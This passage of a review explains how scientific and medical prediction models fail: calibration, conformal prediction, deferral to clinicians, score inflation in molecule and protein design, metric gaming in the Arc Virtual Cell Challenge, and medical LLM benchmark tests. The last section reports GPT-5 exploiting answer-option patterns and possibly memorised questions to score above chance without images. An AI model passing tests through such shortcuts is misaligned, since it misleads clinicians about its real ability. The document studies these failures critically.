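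Physics-based software can also correct some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues took 84 GPCR predictions in which Boltz had found roughly the right pocket but misplaced the ligand, and reran them with docking software. In 45 of them, at least one of the software's first five suggestions placed the ligand well. They then used the refined structures to calculate differences in affinity for 14 series of related molecules. Refinement raised the number of series with a predicted structure that was both close to the measured one and good enough to reproduce the measured affinities from five to 13. Some of the authors work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking and affinity software. Choosing a structure by how well it reproduces measured affinities also requires data that a new project may not have yet.

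A correctly predicted position also doesn't show that a molecule binds well, or at all. Kim and colleagues tried to separate real ligands from failures among molecules that docking had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand's position separated them less well than the docking score or Boltz-2's affinity prediction. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ranked 643 compounds for a target with few known relatives, ranking by molecular weight alone worked better than Boltz-2 and almost as well as Nesso-1.

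The cell models are further from practical use, since the simple baseline is often at least as accurate. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a review of this work, points out that the negative results show that size and pretraining have not been enough so far, not that deep models can't succeed. Until a deep model succeeds, a laboratory choosing which gene pairs to test has little reason to use anything more complex than the additive formula, and it will have to find the pairs that don't fit the formula by experiment.

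## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Doctors and chemists usually can't check a model's answer before they act on it, so it would help them to know which answers to doubt. Most models output a number that looks like a measure of confidence, such as a 90% probability of cancer. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that this number is accurate, particularly for patients or proteins unlike those in the training data.

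### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the model trained on too few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, or when the measurement behind the label is noisy. More examples of the same kind don't reduce it, but better measurements might.

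Both kinds of uncertainty occur in prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 by its appearance under the microscope, and experienced pathologists often disagree about the same slide. A model trained on a million more slides would still be uncertain about those grades. Some rare harmless tissue also looks like cancer, and a model may misread it because its training data had few examples. Collecting more slides of that tissue would help.

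### Measuring calibration

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is something researchers can measure only over groups of patients. They sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average prediction with the share who turned out to have the disease. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

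Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% for 800 patients, and 5% of them have the disease. For another 200 patients, it predicts an average risk of 40%, but only 30% have the disease. The calibration error, averaged over all patients, is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points. But the error is 10 points for the high-risk patients, whose treatment is most likely to depend on the prediction.

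A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 4% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a program that gave every patient a 4% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help nurses identify which patients have sepsis.

A model calibrated at one hospital can be miscalibrated at another just because the disease is rarer there. The label-shift formula from the section on hospitals can correct this. The formula doesn't help if the new hospital defines the disease differently or uses a different scanner, but a hospital with enough labelled cases can adjust the probabilities until they match its own records.

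### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and it guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train a model, and set aside n labelled cases that it has never seen. These are the calibration cases.
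2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives one patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives another patient 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for a blood clot, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

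The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Under exchangeability, this score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the set contains the correct diagnosis.

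This argument does not depend on any facts about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. But the sets are large when the model is bad. If its probabilities are random noise, the sets have to include most of the possible diagnoses to reach 90%, and a doctor learns almost nothing from them.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples that a hospital might have drawn. A hospital that draws one sample of 99 cases and keeps using it will usually have true coverage between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%.

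### Why the guarantee doesn't cover every group

Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B. Average coverage is 90%, as promised, but the method is useless for everyone in group B. Angelopoulos and Bates use this example to distinguish average coverage from coverage for each kind of patient.

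A hospital can get the guarantee for each group by calibrating on each group separately. For 90% coverage, this requires at least nine calibration cases per group. With fewer, the formula's cutoff lies beyond the largest calibration score, so every answer goes into the set. With only nine, the sets will still be erratic. The hospital also has to choose the groups in advance. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible kind of case without assumptions about the data.

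Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If a new scanner makes the model less accurate, the new patients' scores tend to be larger than the calibration scores. Their ranks are then no longer equally likely, and more than 10% of the new scores exceed the threshold. Chemists break the same assumption when they pick the molecules with the best predicted properties, because those molecules no longer resemble the calibration set.

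### A test on prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a model that detects and grades prostate cancer (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, 2022). They trained and calibrated it on 7,788 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, calibrating separately for benign tissue and cancer. They tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

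Without conformal prediction, the model made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With it, at a confidence level of 99.9%, the model made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist because its prediction set contained both answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer. If pathologists misread the flagged biopsies at the 2% rate that Olsson and colleagues cite for pathologists in general, they would add three or four errors, and the total would still be well below 14, though flagged biopsies are probably harder than average.

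The study had too few calibration cases to support its stated confidence level. By the rule above, a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration cases of each class, and the study had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With 366 cases, the guarantee for cancer can be at most about 99.7%.

Grading was much harder. The model alone gave the wrong grade to 33% of the cancers. At a confidence level of 80%, the prediction sets left out the correct grade in 18% of cases, but only 37% of the cancers got a single, correct grade. Much of this uncertainty is probably aleatoric. Olsson and colleagues also tested the 80% sets on 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, and the sets included 83% of the specialists' individual grades. When specialists disagree about a slide, a set containing grades 2 and 3 may describe it better than either grade alone.

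The guarantee failed when Olsson and colleagues trained the model on images from one make of scanner and tested it on slides scanned with another. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed rate at every confidence level. They suggest using such failures as a warning that conditions have changed, since a statistical test could detect the change of scanner from 49 biopsies, and a change of both laboratory and scanner from 10 or 12. The idea is practical, but the study used stored slides and did not test the warning during actual diagnosis.

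### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier whose only classes are "benign" and "cancer" has to divide 100% between them, even if the slide shows tissue absent from its training data, such as liver, so a high probability doesn't show that the input is familiar. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs try to measure this separately. One kind calculates how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images, and flags the image if it is farther away than, say, 99% of ordinary test images. Another kind runs several models trained from different random seeds and flags cases where their predictions differ, because the training data did not determine the answer for those cases.

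Neither kind measures error directly. Every image from a new scanner may look unfamiliar even though the model reads most of them correctly. A model that relies on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung will miss the collapse in a patient without a tube, even though the X-ray may look ordinary.

Conformal sets can also serve as a rough detector of unusual inputs. Olsson and colleagues tested theirs on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, including harmless tissue that resembles cancer. The model alone got 44 (25%) wrong. The conformal version made only three errors, but it flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and gave a definite answer for only the other 36. One in twelve of its definite answers was therefore wrong, at a nominal confidence of 99.9%.

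None of the 179 biopsies got an empty set, which in principle signals an input unlike the training data because no answer fits it. All the flagged biopsies got both answers. Ordinary but difficult biopsies also get both, so a pathologist could not have told from the output whether a flagged biopsy was unlike the training data or just difficult.

### Deferring to a clinician

A system that can identify doubtful cases can pass them to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Newer methods, called learning to defer, also estimate how well the person will do. If a model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan, deferring to a radiologist helps if the radiologist reads 90% of such scans correctly but hurts if that figure is 60%.

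A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues measured how much deferral would have helped in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The study used 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screenings, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Healthcare in Europe reports that a woman's result was normal if the model was confident that the probability of cancer was below a threshold, and that she was recalled for more tests if it was confident that the probability was above the threshold. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

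This hybrid strategy would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, with recall and detection rates comparable to standard practice, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). But the model would have missed a cancer that the radiologists had found in a 52-year-old woman, whose mammogram appears in Healthcare in Europe.

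The study used old mammograms, so no radiologist read only the doubtful cases. Those cases may take longer to read than average, and if they do, a 38% cut in readings would save less than 38% of the time. RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the study's journal, reports that Verboom would like a prospective trial to find out.

The savings also depend on how a hospital uses the model. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that using a model to sort mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with a model may only move the work to the arbitration that follows when two readers disagree.

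More elaborate deferral methods have had mixed results. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared systems that learn when to defer with simpler ones that defer the cases with the most uncertain predictions. The learned systems did well at first but got worse once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of the images, depending on the method, while the simpler ones kept improving. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reported better results with a system that can also show the clinician the model's suggestion when it defers a case. It beat ordinary deferral, the clinicians alone and the model alone.

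Most of these methods assume that people perform equally well whichever cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their deferred cases. After a long run of identical answers, they seemed more likely to switch to a wrong one. If the same happens to radiologists, a system that sends them mostly cancer cases could make them worse at recognising cancer. Fatigue may also change how well people perform, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* proposes a method that adapts to such changes over time.

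### Confidence scores for protein structures

AlphaFold and similar models give confidence scores with their predictions. The pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test) scores each amino acid from 0 to 100, estimating how accurate the predicted structure is around it. The ipTM (interface predicted TM-score) estimates the accuracy of the predicted contact between two molecules, such as a protein and a drug. Part of the network is trained to produce these scores by predicting how well a structure will match the measured one, so the scores, like the structures, can be wrong for proteins unlike those in the training data.

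Disordered regions, the stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape, are a particular problem. They often have a low pLDDT. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts structure in them that doesn't exist, such as a helix in a chain that is always moving, though usually with a low score. But some disordered regions fold when they attach to a partner, and a model can give the folded shape a high score even though the protein doesn't have that shape on its own.

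In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores identify correct predictions of how a ligand binds. Co-folding models start from random noise, so repeated runs can give different structures. The researchers used seven models and 25 predictions for each complex in the Runs N' Poses benchmark. Picking the prediction with the highest ipTM, a confidence score, gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking one at random. In about three-quarters of cases, the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong, so the choice among them made no difference.

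A chemist would therefore gain more from knowing whether to trust the whole batch. Broster and colleagues propose the CORE score, which measures how closely the 25 predictions agree:

1. For each prediction, find the three others in which the ligand's position is most similar, and measure the distances to them.
2. Count any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å, and divide each distance by 2 Å.
3. Average the results over all the predictions, and subtract the average from 1.

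The score is 0.90 if all of these distances are 0.2 Å, and 0 if no two predictions are within 2 Å of each other.

The CORE score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM. The difference was clearest for failures, as only 5.8% of the top predictions were correct among the tenth of complexes with the lowest CORE scores, compared with 27.3% among the tenth with the lowest ipTM. For the highest scores, the two were close, with 96.1% correct for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM. The exact formula for CORE hardly matters, since the distance between the two most similar predictions alone had an AUC of 0.850.

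The CORE score also did better than similarity to the training data (0.771), even though measuring that similarity requires knowing the true structure. This partly solves the problem from the previous section, that chemists can't tell in advance whether a complex is too unfamiliar for a model. Confident errors are still possible, because a model can produce the same wrong structure 25 times. Broster and colleagues tested real complexes and did not test proteins with deliberately ruined binding sites, where a memorised position could make the predictions agree closely on a wrong answer. They also point out that real ligands move, so a future model that reproduced this movement correctly would get a lower score.

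### Using predictions as data

Scientists often want an average over thousands of cases rather than a single prediction. If they run a model on every case and treat its outputs as measurements, the model's errors can bias the average. Suppose biologists want to know whether the sites where cells attach chemical modifications to proteins are more often disordered than other sites. If 20% of both kinds are disordered, but the model misclassifies some modified sites as disordered, the biologists could find a difference that doesn't exist.

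| | Modified sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted disordered, among 10,000 unmeasured sites | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted disordered, among 200 measured sites | 60 | 40 |
| Actually disordered, among the same 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Average error (measurement − prediction) | −10 points | 0 |
| Corrected estimate | 20% | 20% |

The biologists would report a large difference that doesn't exist if they used only the first row. The 95% confidence interval for the modified sites would be 30% plus or minus 0.9 points, which looks very precise. Running the model on more sites would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

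Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for the correction in the last two rows. For an average, it is:

Estimate = average prediction on the unmeasured cases + average of (measurement − prediction) on the measured cases

The margin of error, with n measured and N unmeasured cases, is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[(variance of the errors ÷ n) + (variance of the predictions ÷ N)]

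If the model's only mistakes are the 20 false positives in the table, the corrected estimate for the modified sites is 20%, plus or minus 4.3 points. The margin would be 5.5 points using only the 200 measurements. The predictions add information because the errors vary less than the measurements.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on real data, using 10,803 sites and disorder predictions derived from AlphaFold. Treating the predictions as measurements greatly overstated the association between modification and disorder and gave a confidence interval that was far too narrow. The association was real, and detecting it took 316 measured sites with their method, compared with 799 using measurements alone. The saving was smaller in a study of gene activity in yeast (764 against 900).

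If the predictions are poor, the original method can give less precise estimates than the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, down to none. Another improvement is to choose which cases to measure. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), which also uses the AlphaFold data, every method that used predictions reached a precision that would have required at least twice as many measurements without them.

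The basic method requires measured cases that the model was not trained on, because its errors on training cases would look too small. The measured cases must also be a random sample of the population in question, which existing archives rarely provide. Laboratories can most easily determine the structures of proteins that hold a fixed shape, so a correction calculated from archived structures could badly underestimate the errors in disordered regions. Biologists would have to select proteins at random and measure all of them, including those that are hard to measure.

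## What goes wrong when people or programs optimise against a model's score?

Biologists who measure a random sample of proteins can correct a model's average error, but drug designers rarely want a random sample. They use a model to score thousands or millions of candidates and then make only the few with the highest scores. Even if the model's errors average zero over all the candidates, its scores for those few will be too high.

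### Why the best prediction is usually too high

A candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the model overrates it, and usually both are true. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of the true values. Each prediction is the true value plus the error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

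The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.85 on average, so the top prediction will be about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4. The expected true value behind a prediction is:

Expected true value = prediction × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half, so the top candidate's true value is about 2.7. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

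| Candidates searched | Prediction for the top-scoring candidate | Its true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this example, a larger search still finds better candidates, but they fall further short of their predictions. The outcome is worse when the model makes larger errors on unfamiliar candidates. Suppose half of the 10,000 candidates are unlike the training data, and the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of 3. The highest prediction in the unfamiliar half will be about 11.6, for a candidate with a true value of about 1.2, compared with about 5.2 in the familiar half, for a candidate with a true value of about 2.6. Anyone who picks the highest score will almost always choose the worse of these two candidates.

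### Molecules that only one model rates highly

Some programs design new molecules instead of choosing from a list. They alter a molecule, score the result, keep the changes that raise the score and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting molecules can be very different from any in the training data.

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether the high scores from such searches carry over to other models. They split each of three public datasets in half, one per drug target, and trained a model on the first half to guide the search. Two control models, which the search never used, scored the same molecules. One was trained on the first half with a different random seed, and the other on the second half. As the search went on, scores from the guiding model rose, but the control scores lagged behind, most clearly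 those from the model trained on the second half. Part of the rise therefore came from quirks of the guiding model and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed the cause in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They found that the scoring model and the control models could already disagree about ordinary molecules from the original data, before any search began. With better-suited models, the generated molecules scored well on the controls too. These results point to the scoring model as the cause rather than the search program, but a designer faces the same problem either way. Agreement between two such models is also weaker evidence than a laboratory test, because both halves of a dataset can share the same biases.

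Renz and colleagues also showed how easily a program can satisfy a poor measure of novelty. Their program inserted a single carbon atom into known molecules and scored very well on a standard benchmark for generating realistic new molecules.

### Designed proteins in the laboratory

Protein design has more laboratory evidence on this problem than most fields. Designers create binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for example to block a receptor on a cancer cell. Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. Just 11.6% of the designs bound their target, even though designers generally test only high-scoring proteins.

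Filtering designs with a second, different model can help considerably. Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, started with designs from software that calculates physical energies. They then used AlphaFold 2 or a similar network to check whether each design would fold and bind as intended, which raised the success rate almost tenfold. The two methods make different mistakes, so a design that scores well because of an error in the energy calculation is less likely to pass the second check.

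Many newer programs use AlphaFold 2 to create designs, so it is a less independent check on them. BindCraft, described in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025), adjusts a protein until the version of AlphaFold 2 trained on protein complexes predicts that it will bind. It then filters the results with a version trained only on single proteins. On average, 46.3% of the tested designs worked, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the target. This is a large improvement, but the experiments don't isolate the filter's contribution.

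In Overath and colleagues' data, a score from AlphaFold 3 ranked the designs better than the usual score from AlphaFold 2, with 1.4 times the average precision (a measure of how many of the top-ranked designs work). AlphaFold 3 may be the better model. Another likely reason is that many designers had already selected on AlphaFold 2's score, so the remaining designs differed little on it. AlphaFold 3 will lose this second advantage as designers start to optimise against its score. The two networks also learned from many of the same structures, so they probably share some errors.

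### How a design loop shifts its own data

Protein designers often work in rounds. They measure some proteins, train a model on the results, make the proteins it rates highest, then measure those and train again. The new proteins differ from the training data by design, but which ones get made also depends on errors in that data. If a laboratory overestimates the brightness of one fluorescent protein, the model will overrate similar proteins, and the next round will contain many of them.

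The shift between two hospitals is simpler, because the second hospital's patients would be the same whatever data the model had trained on. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call the design case feedback covariate shift, and they adapt conformal prediction to it in *Conformal Prediction under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*. Their method restores the guarantee that standard conformal prediction loses when designers choose the new cases. For a designed protein, it works as follows:

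1. Guess a value for the protein's brightness, and add the protein to the training data with that value.
2. Remove one protein from this enlarged dataset, and retrain the model on the rest. Calculate how likely the design procedure would then be to propose the removed protein, and divide by how likely the original sampling was to include it. The result is that protein's weight.
3. Repeat this for every protein in the dataset.
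4. Compare the designed protein's prediction error with the weighted errors of the others, and reject the guess if the error is among the most extreme 10%.
5. Try other guesses, and report all those that survive.

The remaining values contain the true brightness at least 90% of the time. Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins whose brightness laboratories had already measured. Designing more aggressively led to higher predictions but also wider intervals, so a designer can see how much certainty is lost by aiming for higher predictions.

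The method requires knowing how likely the original sampling and the design procedure each are to choose a given protein. A designer can calculate these probabilities for a library built at random and a simple design rule, but usually not for an archive of past experiments or a chemist's judgement. The 90% is also an average over designs from the procedure, so it doesn't apply to a design picked afterwards because it looks best.

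### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

People, like programs, can exploit a score. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, launched a contest to predict how cells respond when biologists turn down a gene, with a first prize of $100,000. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, covering 300 genes. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute launches Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025), 150 genes were for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test.

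The overall score combined three metrics, each measured relative to a baseline that predicted averages from the training data:

- **Differential expression score.** Did the model identify which genes became more or less active?
- **Perturbation discrimination score.** Was the prediction for each altered gene closer to its own measured result than to the results for other genes?
- **Mean absolute error.** How far off was the predicted activity, averaged over all genes?

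In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025), teams were not penalised for scoring below the baseline, so they could ignore this metric and concentrate on the other two.

This left the discrimination score open to a trick. It adds up the differences between predicted and measured changes over all genes. If a team multiplies its predicted changes p by a number k large enough that each exceeds the measured change t, the distance becomes:

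Σ|k × p − t| = k × Σ|p| − Σ(sign of p × t)

The first term on the right is the same whichever measured result the prediction is compared with, so only the second term affects the ranking. The second term depends on the direction of the predicted changes but not their size. Suppose turning down gene A changes two other genes by 3 and 3, and turning down gene B changes them by 0.5 and −0.5.

| Prediction for gene A | Distance from A's result | Distance from B's result | Closer to | Average error per gene |
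|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 1 | B (wrong) | 2.5 |
| The same, multiplied by 100 | 94 | 100 | A (right) | 47 |

The second prediction gets a better discrimination score although its sizes are absurd, and the only metric that would have penalised those sizes no longer counted. Before the deadline, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that participants were multiplying their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms of the counts. In some cases, random data treated this way scored higher than the top models.

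Teams could also exploit the data that Arc supplied, which included the number of cells for each altered gene and the typical number of RNA molecules counted per cell. The participant claudiachu99, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, found that these figures were clearly related to how many genes had changed, probably because strong alterations kill cells or slow their growth. This is data leakage, since a biologist would have these figures only after doing the experiment that the model is meant to replace.

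The prizewinners knew how the scoring worked. The second-placed team designed its model around the metrics, and the third-placed team scaled its predictions to raise the discrimination score. Arc says that the scaling was not a bug as such and that teams still needed real biological signal to identify the changed genes. This is fair, as the toy prediction above did get the directions of change right. But a highly ranked model could have badly misled a biologist who needed to know how much a gene would change.

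Arc chose not to change the rules during the contest and added a $100,000 Generalist Prize instead. It ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries on seven metrics, and a team from the company Altos Labs had the best average rank. Simple methods also did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a model first published in 1970 that led the main leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. The same team came third on the generalist leaderboard, according to Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026).

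Arc concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all metrics, though they had improved at telling alterations apart and identifying which genes changed. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene changed in the training data, because deep learning alone did not reliably beat the baselines.

### The redesigned challenge of 2026

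The second contest was harder to win by exploiting one metric. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a score that combines six metrics. Teams received no training data from the six cell lines in the task, only measurements of unaltered cells and a list of genes for each line. The public leaderboard used three of the lines, and Arc held back the other three until two weeks before the deadline.

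Arc announced the results in November 2026. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two, came second with 0.3348, and Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company, came third with 0.3263. The second and seventh scores differed by only 0.0198.

The leading teams mostly took results from real experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. They could do this because public data from one leukaemia cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. Illumina had its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines, but FlowState used 222 public datasets and no pretrained model. Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu* (2026) reports that one of FlowState's members was a fourth-year pharmacy student. Xaira had a foundation model trained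 on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's output with existing measurements.

According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis found that the models had mainly learned what cells have in common. When biologists turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten best models on the leaderboard predicted similarities from 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said the models did not yet improve much on using a measurement from another cell line.

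Some very unrealistic predictions also did well on the new score. On the leaderboard cell lines, an alteration typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Illumina (2026) says its predictions matched the experiments most closely across a wide range of biologically meaningful metrics, and they did get the best combined score. But a laboratory that followed up all 500 genes would waste most of its effort.

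Small differences in rank meant little. Changing only how a program turned a predicted average into individual cells could move the score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place. Scores on the leaderboard and the final test agreed well across 638 teams, but positions within the leaderboard's top 20 changed much more. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, since the highest leaderboard scores are partly luck. The final test also used different cell lines, which may also have contributed.

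### Which remedies help?

A designer can penalise candidates that are unlike the training data. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, the formula for expected true value gives the exact penalty. It multiplies the prediction of 11.6 by 1/10 and the prediction of 5.2 by 1/2, so the better candidate ranks first. In practice nobody knows the size of the errors for unfamiliar molecules, and researchers don't agree on how to measure unfamiliarity. A heavy penalty also rules out the new kinds of molecule that many projects are looking for.

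An ensemble, which averages the scores of several models, reduces the errors. With four models whose errors are independent, the best of 10,000 candidates in the first example would be worth about 3.4 instead of 2.7. But models trained on the same data share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove. A search can also find candidates that every model scores too highly.

A held-out scorer, a model that plays no part in the search, gives a less inflated estimate of how good the candidates are. Once designers discard every candidate that it scores poorly, it becomes part of the selection, and its scores for the survivors will be too high as well. They can still use it as a filter, as the binder results show, but they need another scorer or an experiment to estimate the success rate.

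Early experiments are the strongest remedy because they don't share the model's errors. If a laboratory could accurately measure the 100 top-scoring candidates out of 10,000 in the first example, the best would be worth about 3.8, almost as much as the best overall. Testing some randomly chosen candidates too costs a little more, but it shows how much the model improves on chance and provides data for the next model on candidates that the current one wrongly rejects.

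*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model of cell responses to search 15,000 compounds for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB. Engineered immune cells can recognise this protein and kill the cells that carry it. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026), the researchers tested five of the compounds in the laboratory. One raised the protein's level in all three cell lines and improved killing in two, while the others worked only in some lines. Five compounds are too few to estimate a success rate, and the results come from cells in a dish, but they are better evidence than the model's scores.

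## How do large language models fail when patients and clinicians use them?

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to give helpful answers. The same model can draft a clinic letter, summarise a patient's records or answer a question about chest pain. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) cites accuracy of about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. But a worried patient's message, unlike an exam question, usually omits relevant facts, includes many irrelevant ones and comes without a list of possible answers.

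### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short description of a patient with a medical image. The questions came from two collections, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the questions to see what the models' scores depended on. The table shows the results for GPT-5, one of the two best models on the NEJM questions.

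| Change | Questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 1,141 from JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image | 743 from NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image | 175 from NEJM that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, without the image | The same 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, with the image | The same 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, without the image | The same 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
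| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, with the image | The same 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap the image for one that makes another option correct | 40 from NEJM | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Clinicians judged that most of the JAMA questions can be answered from the text, so the small drop on them isn't a fault in the model. For the same reason, a high score on these questions is poor evidence that a model can read images.

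Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions without the images, and the text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. It may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are public. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from other questions, its score fell to exactly 20%, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. Exam writers tend to base the wrong options on the right one, and a model can learn to pick the option that the others resemble.

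GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on these questions without the image because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing scan in a clinic, but the benchmark counts it as an error, so GPT-4o ranks below models that guess. The prompts did encourage guessing, because they told the models to reply only with an option. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's score rose by about five points, as if it had one fewer plausible option to eliminate, and it didn't use "Unknown" to express doubt.

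The shuffling test is weaker evidence. When the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on the order of the options and suggest that the gain may be chance, but a drop of this size could also be chance.

Swapping the image produced the largest drop in the best models' scores, and these models often kept the same answer after the swap. This test used only 40 questions, and the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 was still more accurate than GPT-4o on the swapped images, even though GPT-4o's score rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. A hospital that compared only the change in score would therefore pick the less accurate model.

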